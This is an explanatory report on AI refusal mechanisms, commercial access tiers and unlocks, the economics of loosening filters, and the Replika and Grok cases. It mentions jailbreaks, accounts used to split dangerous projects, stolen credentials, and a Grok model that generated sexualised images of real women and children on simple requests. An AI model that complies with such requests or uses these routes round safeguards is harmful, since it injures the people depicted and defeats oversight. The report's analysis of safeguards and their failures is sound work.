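# Commercial incentives, AI access tiers and the integrity of refusals

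## How AI refusals work and what an access tier can change

A refusal occurs when an AI service withholds requested help for safety or policy reasons. The user may see a polite "no" from the model, a blocked message, or an answer from a weaker model than the one they picked. Typical examples involve requests for help with biological weapons or malicious software. All the large sellers of language models refuse some requests, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure.

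These companies also sell access in tiers. An access tier is a class of customer with its own price, models, limits and safeguards, such as free users, monthly subscribers, programmers who pay by the volume of text, or a bank or ministry with a negotiated contract. The baseline is the set of safeguards for customers with no special arrangement. An unlock is a change that lets a customer get help the company refuses by default. Selling unlocks creates a conflict of interest, because the same company decides what is too dangerous to provide and earns money by providing it. Whether this conflict weakens the remaining refusals depends partly on how refusals are produced, because some of the mechanisms behind them are much easier than others to switch off for one customer.

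### The layers of a refusal

The refusals that most users recognise come from the model itself, which developers train to refuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the usual method. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on examples. Some show a harmful request with a refusal for the model to imitate. Others pair a harmful reply with a harmless one and mark the harmless one as better. Developers also include ordinary questions with helpful answers, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. The resulting behaviour is part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so every customer who uses that model gets it.

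The habit of refusing was also fairly shallow as of 2025. Shah and colleagues cite research that traced most of the effect to the first few word-fragments of a reply, and they warn that an adversary may bypass it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to defeat the training. Later models resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports high refusal rates against a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them written by an attacking model not used in the training. OpenAI ran those tests with its production filters off because the model's own refusals are only one layer of its defences.

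The filters are another. A classifier is a separate program that scores prompts or replies for danger and can block or redirect them. OpenAI's image generator, for example, runs one check on the user's text and pictures and another on the finished image before the user sees it. Anthropic trains its text classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", here a written list of harmful and harmless topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, found that including the harmless topics improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifier could then distinguish harmful from harmless requests more exactly. The provider also chooses a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks. A lower threshold stops more dangerous requests but produces more false refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests.

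Running a large classifier over every message is expensive, so developers can arrange detectors in a cascade instead. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews this approach. A probe, a very small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all the traffic, and a more expensive classifier checks only what the probe flags.

A classifier can send a request to another model instead of ending the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released to the general public in 2026, a request that trips the biology classifier goes to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological skill. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a fallback. The user gets an answer, but not from the stronger model, so a fallback is a partial refusal. The triggers listed in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*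 include offensive hacking techniques, much of virology, toxicology and drug design, and attempts to copy the model by harvesting its outputs. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before any reply begins, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

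The remaining layer monitors accounts over time. A person planning harm can split a project into questions that each look innocent, or spread them over several accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual exchanges and then searches the summaries for patterns of abuse. The company may then warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account.

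Providers need records to monitor for abuse over time. When other companies' software calls OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep the customer's prompts and replies, though classifiers still check each request as it passes. But some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). For all customers, including those with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law obliges it to report.

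### What a provider can change for one customer

Training is the only one of these layers that is part of the model. The classifiers, the fallback rule and the logs are software around it, and the provider can tie that software to the account behind each request. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) describes a system in which a classifier checks whether the model's answer falls in a restricted category, such as virology. If it does, the user receives the answer only if they have permission for that category. Wybitul also considered training separate models for different classes of user but judged it impractical, since a provider might have to maintain dozens of them. OpenAI already uses something close to the classifier approach in cybersecurity. It gives security specialists it has vetted what it calls "lower classifier-based refusals".

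An unlock of this sort amounts to a changed setting, as does a waiver of logging, which an approved OpenAI customer can switch on for a whole organisation or a single project. A provider can also change a lot through the classifier alone. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier, retrained the classifier, and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. That change applied to all users, but because the filter is separate from the model, a provider can also treat one customer differently.

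Training is harder to vary, but it is no longer fixed. A provider can build a separate model for a particular group. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced one such model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. A provider can also train one model to behave in more than one way. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has a refusal boundary that the company can tighten for users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI does not describe using this method to loosen refusals, but there is no obvious reason it couldn't be used that way.

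Once the classifiers and account settings exist, reducing refusals for one more customer takes very little engineering, so the main expense is finding out who the customer is. Wybitul puts a basic identity check at under $2 per user, paid once. Judging whether a laboratory has good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens presumably costs far more, since it takes specialists and time. Providers can therefore run unlocks most cheaply by doing the least vetting.

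Outsiders have little influence over that choice. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty controls that could operate while a model is in use and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. The rating assumes, however, that the company serving the model cooperates, which is uncertain when the company earns money by relaxing a control.

### Payment, contract and verification

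In a paid unlock, payment is the only condition for getting the content or the capability. A buyer's card gives the seller a billing name and perhaps some evidence of age, but no information about what the buyer intends. A product with a published price is not a paid unlock if the seller also vets buyers. Anthropic advertises its restricted model Mythos 5.2 from $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, but provides it only to vetted organisations, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

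Other unlocks depend on contract status. An exemption is an unlock, or a waiver of monitoring, that a provider grants by contract to a particular organisation. Microsoft lets Azure customers who meet additional eligibility criteria apply to modify its abuse monitoring, for instance because they do not want Microsoft to store their prompts or let its staff review them. OpenAI requires prior approval for zero data retention, makes the customer responsible for its own users' conduct, and directs enquiries about eligibility to its sales team. Providers have good reasons to treat a hospital or a bank differently from an anonymous account, because such an organisation handles data that it may have no right to share, and it can be sued. But the contract is with the organisation, and the provider may know nothing about the employee or end customer who types the request.

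Verified identity and purpose is the most demanding condition. It is modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a seller verifies who a customer is and what they do, before and during the service. The law requires banks to perform these checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a version for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train AI, which would require proof of identity and documentation of the intended project. For access to dangerous capabilities, Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers could ask for government-issued ID, consult lists of known terrorists and screen a user's past queries. Developers could also require a statement of intended use and check whether later queries match it.

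Identity is much easier to establish than purpose. Wybitul expects a plain ID check mainly to deter people and leave a trail for investigators, and would require a professional credential, such as a biosafety certificate, for the riskiest topics. Providers also combine conditions. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security teams, depends on identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and a legal attestation.

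### The safety case for tiers

Wybitul shows why a filter that reads only the words of a request will make mistakes. A vaccine researcher may need to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so may someone who wants to build a virus that escapes the immune system. The provider must either refuse the researcher or help the attacker. Details typed into the chat, such as "I work at a hospital", do not show which of them is asking, because anyone can type them. Anthropic gives a similar example from drug research, where scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure.

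A provider that knows who is asking can answer a request from one person and refuse the same request from another. Wybitul argues that if the provider asks for verification only on requests it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can only gain, and safety need not suffer as long as verification is strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. The argument depends mostly on that last condition, which the paper doesn't test because it is a high-level proposal.

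Extending verification to questions that models now answer freely would do more for safety, because it would hinder people who break a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces. It would also burden honest users. Wybitul expects that burden to be small in biology, where only about 0.85% of queries would face the extra step even if every question about pathogens required verification. For comparison, Anthropic's early classifiers wrongly refused around 0.5% of queries, according to the paper. The right balance in other fields would depend on liability, regulation and, as Wybitul acknowledges, business priorities.

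Shah and colleagues argue that if only vetted groups can reach a dangerous capability, fewer would-be attackers can try jailbreaks on it. In cybersecurity, the same reasoning is called differential access. Its proponents add that attackers may get comparable tools anyway, from freely downloadable models or by theft, in which case refusing everyone leaves defenders worse equipped than attackers. Under differential access, developers would share low-risk capabilities widely, put riskier ones behind identity checks and fine-grained permissions, and give the most dangerous ones only to a few trusted defenders.

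Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, apply the principle to AI as a whole. Under their proposal, anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations would get the most capable systems, with full logging and a way to cut off access. A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record. Whichever of these indicates the most restrictive tier would decide, so a developer could not lower a system's tier by declaring a harmless purpose. Toh and Jain want an independent body, rather than the developers, to set the tiers. They do not claim that tiered access eliminates misuse.

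Verifying an account does not guarantee who is using it, since a thief who takes over the account also takes over its permissions. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has seen attempted misuse involving stolen enterprise credentials. Wybitul also objects that a system linking real names to sensitive questions invites surveillance, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could be shut out.

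### Four tests of integrity

These arguments support basing access tiers on risk but not on revenue, though the two kinds of tier can look alike from outside. The integrity of refusals is the degree to which they are based on risk and stated rules rather than on the customer's value to the seller. Four questions help to assess it in a given case.

1. Does the condition for the unlock track risk? A biosafety certificate is some evidence that a virology answer will be in safe hands, and a premium subscription is none. Much depends on the content. With sexual material the main worry may be that the user is a child, and a reliable age check would then track the risk quite well without any inquiry into purpose.

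2. Are some things refused at any price? OpenAI continues to block credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of third parties' systems even for the security specialists it has vetted. Without a limit of this kind, a large enough customer can treat any refusal as a matter for negotiation.

3. Does monitoring rise or fall with the unlock? Toh and Jain would have record-keeping increase with capability. Zero data retention can produce the reverse, with the provider keeping the fewest records on some of its largest customers. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention with Fable 5, arguing that it cannot detect the most sophisticated misuse without comparing stored data across accounts and over time. Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage,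 Anthropic's software scans them, and the alerts go to the customer's staff with no human review at Anthropic. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, which by Anthropic's own argument leaves a gap in detection. OpenAI is testing a similar system that tells the company the category and severity of an alert but not the content behind it. Both systems provide more monitoring than plain zero data retention and less than logs that the provider's own investigators can read.

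4. Does the baseline stay put, with exceptions published and revocable? A provider that sells unlocks might relax the rules for everyone else as well, or grant exceptions that nobody outside can see. Movement in the baseline is not proof of decay. Anthropic's change to the biology classifier let through many more questions from ordinary users, but its target was false refusals, and the company checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests. In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company paired reduced refusals for defenders with a promise of stronger baseline safeguards for all users. As for revocation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer on a given model, with written notice, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. That rule is public,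 though the list of customers who hold the exemption is not.

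## Why a seller might loosen or keep a refusal

A company that sells an AI model can make two mistakes with a risky request. If it refuses a legitimate customer, it loses revenue, either immediately or when the customer leaves. If it helps someone malicious, most of the harm falls on other people, such as the owner of a computer the attacker breaks into. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Because the first mistake hurts the company more than the second, the company has a financial reason to refuse less often than would be best for society, even if nobody there wishes any harm.

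### A worked example

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests a month in a risky field such as computer security, and one in a thousand is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and 999,000 legitimate ones. A classifier stops 95% of the malicious requests and mistakenly stops 5% of the legitimate ones, so each month it produces 950 correct refusals and 49,950 false ones. Even a fairly accurate classifier can stop about 53 legitimate requests for every malicious one, because legitimate requests are so much more common.

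Suppose also that answering a legitimate request is worth $2. Removing the classifier would create $99,900 of value a month and let 950 more malicious requests through. Society gains from the removal only if the average malicious request does less than about $105 of harm ($99,900 divided by 950).

If the provider collects the full $2 but bears only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and so on, it profits from removing the classifier until the harm per malicious request reaches about $2,100. Between $105 and $2,100, removal is profitable for the provider but a net loss for society.

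Society's limit is *H* = *v* × *f*(1 − *m*) / (*d* × *m*), where *v* is the value of a legitimate request, *f* the share of legitimate requests that the classifier stops, *d* the share of malicious requests that it stops, and *m* the malicious share of all requests. The seller's limit is *H* multiplied by the share of the value it collects and divided by the share of the harm it bears. A seller that collects a small share of the value but bears a large share of the harm will therefore be too strict. This may well be true of a free service, where one more answer earns almost nothing and a scandal is expensive.

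If a better classifier stopped only 0.5% of legitimate requests, society's limit under the formula would drop to about $10.50, and there would be much less reason to remove the classifier for anyone.

Large customers make the problem worse. Suppose one company sends all million requests on behalf of its own users, and threatens to move to a rival unless the provider switches the classifier off. The provider could now lose all its revenue from the account, up to $1,998,000 a month, so giving in is profitable until the harm per malicious request reaches about $40,000, even though the requests are no less dangerous than before. The provider counts all of that revenue as a loss, although most of it would go to a rival and so should hardly count as a loss to society.

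### Verification and fees

Now suppose the provider removes the classifier only for verified customers, and only 0.01% of their requests are malicious. In a million such requests, removal unblocks 49,995 legitimate ones and lets through 95 malicious ones. Society's limit rises tenfold, to about $1,050. This is the safety case for tiers, and it depends entirely on the check excluding nine in ten attackers. The basic identity check that Wybitul priced at under $2 per user might not do so, because it establishes customers' identities but not their intentions.

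For the most dangerous requests, hardly any check would be good enough. If a malicious request did $1,000,000 of harm on average, removing the refusal would be justified only if fewer than about one request in 9.5 million were malicious. No provider could promise that, which is a reason to refuse some requests no matter how much a customer would pay.

A fee selects customers by their willingness to pay, and the result depends on who declines. The table compares two invented cases. In both, the customers who make half of the legitimate requests pay for the unlock, and the rest remain subject to the classifier. Paying customers make a tenth of the malicious requests in one case and nine tenths in the other.

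| Who gets the unlock | Legitimate requests freed | Malicious requests let through | Society's limit per malicious request | Seller's limit (bears 5% of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49,950 | 950 | about $105 | about $2,100 |
| Verified customers | 49,995 | 95 | about $1,050 | about $21,000 |
| Payers, if most attackers won't pay | 24,975 | 95 | about $530 | about $10,500 |
| Payers, if most attackers will pay | 24,975 | 855 | about $58 | about $1,170 |

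A fee screens out attackers when each account earns them little. A spammer who needs thousands of accounts and makes a few cents from each can't afford $50 for every one. Meta has tried this approach with "penalty bids" that charge suspected scam advertisers more. But an extortionist who hopes to make $50,000 from a single break-in will readily pay the same $50, or charge it to a stolen card. The fee also turns away students and hobbyists, so the paying group can end up more dangerous than the general public, as in the last row of the table. The table probably makes fees look more effective than they are, because it counts every malicious request as equally harmful. The attackers who keep paying are those who expect to gain the most, and they may also do the most damage.

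### How users react to refusals

These sums assume that refusals cost the seller money. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, sees replies from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, then trained a program to label the rest. The program separated refusals on ethical or safety grounds from "technical" refusals, in which the model lacks the information or ability to answer, and was 88% accurate on a held-out test.

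Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%. Against an ordinary reply, ethical refusals won 4% of the time. After adjusting for the models involved and the length and relevance of the replies, Pasch estimated that refusing on ethical grounds lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points.

Users were a little more forgiving when the request was plainly bad. Ethical refusals won 15% of the time on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as illicit, and 7% on prompts it did not flag. But 70% of the refused prompts were unflagged, and these often concerned things like jokes or cheating in video games. Many of these were probably false refusals, though not all, because the tool misses some dangerous requests. A company could win back some goodwill by fixing the false refusals, without helping anyone dangerous.

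A seller could also refuse more gracefully. In Pasch's data, longer refusals did better, and replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of the time against an ordinary answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), found that partial compliance (giving general information without actionable details) cut negative perceptions by over 50% compared with a flat refusal, but that models rarely did this by default.

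Votes on a testing website are free to cast and provide little evidence about lost sales. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer by measuring whether people continued a conversation. Comparing refused and answered conversations directly would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Kireyev instead used the randomness in models' responses. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so chat logs contain something like a natural experiment. The analysis matched similar prompts, adjusted for their content and riskiness, and checked whether the user sent another message.

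The logs covered 15 models, several from 2023, on two public chat services. Kireyev could make a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment sometimes made a large difference. For Koala-13b, it shrank the raw gap from 21 points to about 3.

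The effect of a refusal also depended on who was asking. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced engagement by 7.6 points among general users but only 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts. In a similar sample for GPT-3.5, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the refused request. Some of the people most determined to get a risky answer therefore stay after a refusal, and a company that judged its refusals by engagement alone could mistake their persistent probing for satisfaction. Kireyev measured engagement only within a single conversation, so the results can't show how many people cancel a subscription. Both services also attracted enthusiasts and testers more than typical customers.

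One experiment suggests that sellers shouldn't expect users to reward restraint. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on 599 people who each rated 18 exchanges with an AI system. Some replies were correct, some were false, and in most groups some were refusals. Participants liked correct answers best, false answers next and refusals least, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining refusals made them more acceptable if they were rare, but not if they were frequent. People also rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did. These refusals were for lack of knowledge, not safety, so the result may not fully apply to safety refusals.

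### Selling relief from false refusals

If false refusals annoy customers, a seller can reduce them for everyone or charge some customers to avoid them. Charging customers different prices based on what they will pay is called price discrimination. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) observes that manufacturers sometimes damage part of their own output to do this. In a well-known case described in the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), IBM launched a cheaper laser printer in 1990 that ran at half the speed of its existing one. *PC Magazine* discovered that the two machines were identical, except that IBM had added a few chips to slow the cheaper one.

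Selling a damaged version alongside the full one does not always raise profit. McAfee (2007) gives the condition in *Pricing Damaged Goods*. Suppose a customer would pay *v* for the full product and λ(*v*) for the damaged one, and either version costs *c* to make. Selling both raises profit if the ratio (λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, around the price that the firm would charge for the full version alone. Put simply, the damage has to spoil the product most for the customers who value it most. If it removes the same proportion of value for everybody, the firm does better selling only the full version. In the lecture notes *Pricing*, McAfee (2006) advises damaging only the parts that high-value customers want. An airline does this when it reserves cheap fares for people who stay over a Saturday night, which bothers business travellers much more than tourists.

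False refusals fit this description well. A filter for biology or hacking hardly affects someone who wants a recipe, but it gets in the way of biologists and security specialists, who may pay a lot for a model that works. McAfee's theory is about ordinary products, so applying it to refusals is an inference. An invented example shows how the incentive could work.

Suppose a model has 100 professional users and 400 casual ones, and serving them costs nothing extra. Professionals would pay $100 a month for an unlocked version without false refusals, but only $30 for the filtered version. Casual users would pay $20 for the unlocked version and $18 for the filtered one. If the seller offers only the filtered version, its best price is $18, which earns $9,000 a month. If it adds the unlocked version, it can charge professionals $88, which leaves them as well off as before and raises its revenue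 to $16,000. At $85, both the seller and the professionals would be better off than before. Deneckere and McAfee noted that damaged goods can benefit all sides, and the unlocked version does so here when it first appears, provided no buyer is malicious.

If an engineer found a way to remove most of the false refusals from the filtered version without making it less safe, the professionals would then pay $90 for it and the casual users $20. A seller with no unlock to sell would have a reason to adopt the improvement, because it could charge everyone $20 and raise its revenue from $9,000 to $10,000. A seller with an unlock would have a reason not to adopt it, because it would have to cut the price of its unlocked version to about $30 to keep the professionals from switching to the improved cheap version, and its revenue would fall from $16,000 to $11,000.

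This can happen if a company gives lower priority to fixing false refusals, even if it never adds them on purpose the way IBM added its chips. But McAfee's result applies to firms with market power, and a competitor with a better filter could take the neglected customers. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on its public model to reduce false refusals, even though it also sells a restricted model. That is the opposite of what the damaged-goods theory would predict, though it is only one company's decision about one filter.

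Neglect of this kind would be hard for outsiders to detect. McAfee had heard from consultants that FedEx held back its cheaper two-day packages so that they would not arrive early. To test this, McAfee sent two packages to each of four destinations, one by two-day delivery and one by a more expensive service. FedEx held three of the four two-day packages in Los Angeles for a day and then delivered them overnight. The fourth arrived early. Researchers could test AI tiers similarly by sending the same legitimate requests to each one.

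### Advertising and subscriptions

How a company charges may also affect how strict and how accurate its filters are. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models this for social media. Each user has a position *x* between 0 (mild) and 1 (extreme) and posts content to match. Users gain α*x* from posting, so extreme users gain the most. They also gain a fixed amount *v* from reading, minus a penalty for everything they see that is more extreme than their own posts. The platform deletes all posts above a cutoff it chooses. It loses the users who wrote them but may attract milder users who would otherwise stay away.

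A platform funded by advertising wants as many users as possible, while one that charges a subscription also cares how much each user will pay. Liu and colleagues found that the advertising platform is more likely to moderate at all, but that the subscription platform is stricter when both do. Each platform's best cutoff is √(2*v*) under advertising and √(2*v*/3) under subscriptions. With *v* at 0.25 and α at 0.2, the advertising platform deletes everything above 0.71 and the subscription platform everything above 0.41. A planner maximising users' total welfare would choose about 0.61, so the advertising platform deletes too little and the subscription platform too much.

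In the model, a subscription platform always prefers a more accurate filter, because it can charge for the improvement. An advertising platform may prefer a filter that makes mistakes even if a perfect one is free, because the mistakes let some extreme users stay, and advertisers pay for those users too. Liu and colleagues also compared the written policies of 103 real platforms. Only two did not moderate, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms with advertising tended to have looser rules. They describe this evidence as consistent with the model but not conclusive.

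Only part of this carries over to AI. On social media, extreme posts drive away other customers, so the platform bears some of the harm. Chatbot conversations are private, so one customer never sees the dangerous answer that another receives, and the victims of that answer may not be customers. Even the planner in the model counts only the welfare of users. The result about accuracy is more useful. A company that charges one subscription price gains by removing false refusals, like the seller above who had no unlock. Adding a more expensive tier with fewer refusals can reverse that incentive, even though the company still earns its money from subscriptions.

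### Reasons to stay strict

Liability, regulation and reputation can push a seller to keep a refusal by making it bear more of the harm. In the worked example, if courts made the provider pay for 20% of the harm instead of 5%, its limit would fall from about $2,100 to about $530. But a victim would have to show that the model's help made a difference, which is difficult when an attacker has used several tools. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

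Regulators can avoid the first of these problems by penalising the missing safeguard itself, as they do when they fine banks for poor identity checks. An expected penalty of $99,900 a month would cancel the provider's gain from removing the classifier, but if the regulator had only a 1% chance of noticing each month, the fine would have to be about $10 million. If fines were small or inspections rare, the provider could still profit from removing the classifier after paying any fines.

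Bad publicity can hurt a company faster than a lawsuit can, but only over what the public sees. A screenshot of an obscene reply can embarrass a company within hours, whereas the public may never learn that a model helped with a break-in. Fear of bad publicity may therefore make a company strict about offensive material and less careful about dangerous material. It might also make a company stricter where more of the public is watching. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini through both their websites and their APIs, and found that moderation was consistently more conservative on the websites. Fear of bad publicity could explain this, but so could the presence of children on the websites.

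Business customers differ in how strict they want a model to be. A bank that puts a chatbot in front of its clients will take the blame for what it writes, so it has good reason to pay for a strict model. A security firm or a drug company that uses the model internally wants fewer refusals. If all of them had to share one setting, the cautious buyers would help keep it strict for everybody. Once the seller can adjust the filters for each account, the bank gets its strict version and has no more reason to care what the others get. Tiers can therefore weaken one of the commercial pressures that support the baseline. The bank may in any case be more concerned about rude replies and bad financial advice than about weapons.

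Competition adds to the pressure to loosen refusals. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used choices from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Some of that business comes from customers the stricter models refused by mistake, and some presumably comes from people they were right to refuse. Requiring all models to follow the same moderation policy would remove the penalty for being stricter than a rival, but Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that it could further concentrate the market in favour of proprietary models.

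## Sexual content as a paid feature: Replika and Grok

Some of the clearest examples of paid unlocks involve sexual content, because companies have openly offered it as a reason to subscribe. The app Replika sold erotic conversation with an invented character. In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI kept an image tool in its chatbot, Grok, open to subscribers while people were using it to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. The main danger with Replika was that the customer might be a child or emotionally fragile, while the person harmed through Grok was usually the one in the photograph, who had no part in the purchase.

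### Replika's erotic roleplay

Replika, an app launched in 2017 by the San Francisco company Luka, lets users design a character and chat with it, sometimes for years. Free users could have the character as a friend, while subscribers could make it a romantic partner and engage in erotic roleplay, acting out sexual scenes with it by text. Reuters reported in March 2023 that about 250,000 of Replika's two million users paid $69.99 a year. That would be roughly $17.5 million a year, but the subscription also included features such as voice calls, so outsiders could not tell how much of the revenue depended on sex.

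On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Garante objected that Replika had no way to check ages and did not block users even when they wrote that they were children. It also saw a risk to emotionally fragile adults. Charging for a subscription did not address either objection, since fragile adults could pay and anyone could use the free version.

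Around the same time, subscribers in many countries found that the chatbot had begun to deflect sexual messages. The timing suggests the order played a part, but the order applied only to Italy, and Luka changed the app for everyone. Luka described the new filters as a safety measure.

Many users took the change very badly. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treated the change as a natural experiment and found that users felt a different companion had replaced the one they knew. This feeling predicted more mourning and a lower valuation of the "new" companion, and experiments showed the same pattern. Users of such companions also reported feeling closer to them than to their best human friend. The reaction to Replika's change was much stronger than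 the one Kireyev measured in chat logs. Replika's customers had lost something they already had and, in many cases, had paid for.

Luka had removed the content on safety grounds, but in late March 2023 it partly gave way and let anyone who had joined before 1 February 2023 switch back to the older version, erotic roleplay included. It left the filters on for newer customers. A customer's join date is no evidence of their age or state of mind, so Luka must have chosen this group for other reasons. The earlier customers had the strongest grievance and were probably the most likely to cancel or ask for a refund.

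The Garante concluded its case two years later, fining Luka €5 million in a decision dated April 2025 and announced that May. It found that Luka had processed users' data without a proper legal basis, given them inadequate information about the processing, and failed to check their ages. It considered the age checks Luka added later still deficient. The fine was for the missing safeguards, not for selling erotic content, which the Garante did not forbid.

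### Grok before the paywall

X (formerly Twitter) and xAI belong to the same group. In the summer of 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and short-video generator, at first to paying subscribers. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* describes its "spicy" setting as removing protections on adult content. This paid feature covered real people almost from the start. That August, a reporter for The Verge who had paid $30 for a subscription asked for a video of the singer Taylor Swift at a festival, chose "spicy", and got one in which she undressed. The app's only age check was a request for the user's year of birth.

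Later in the year xAI made image generation available on X for free, within daily limits. A user could tag the Grok account in a reply to somebody else's photograph and ask for an edit, and the account would post the result publicly. Requests to undress people grew through December. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply.

In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million images, or 41% of the total, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital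 Hate, a group that researches online abuse, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, which implies a total of about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, and the group estimated from these that there were more than 23,000 in total. Because that estimate is based on only 101 cases, it could easily be off by a fifth in either direction.

Much of the gap between 1.8 million and three million comes from what each team counted. The center included men and children, and counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Neither method could establish who had consented. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, offers some evidence on consent. It drew on 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from the last week of December, and found that 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies to other people's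 posts. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, mostly women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18.

Musk later blamed "adversarial hacking", according to Lawfare, and wrote that he was not aware of any naked images of minors. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked, so users had not needed to circumvent anything. Grok therefore had hardly any effective refusals in this area before X began to charge.

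### January 2026, step by step

During the night of 8 to 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the Grok account. Anyone else who asked got an automatic reply, quoted in 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*: "You can subscribe to unlock these features." The subscription cost $8 a month. Images generated for subscribers still appeared in public, where people who had not paid could see them.

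The $8 fee applied only to requests made in a public reply, so users who paid it were mainly paying for convenience. CNN reported that any user of X could still alter a picture with the "edit image" button, and that Grok's separate website and app still made images for free. A person who wanted to undress somebody in a picture could do it there without paying.

Officials in Europe rejected the change the same day. Associated Press' *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier: "Paid subscription or non-paid subscription, we don't want to see such images." A spokesman for the British prime minister called the change insulting to victims and said X had shown it could move quickly when it wanted to. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following days.

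On 14 January X announced measures that covered subscribers too. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes the company's safety team as saying it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". X would also block all users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. The paywall remained, so subscribers could still get images that free users could not, but in principle these no longer included real people edited into revealing clothing.

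Practice lagged behind the announcement. Matthews (2026), in *The Washington Times*, found on 15 January that free users could still change pictures through the edit button, and staff at The Verge could still produce "nudified" ones. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had said nothing about the separate website and app. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding full nudity there, and people it suspected were minors.

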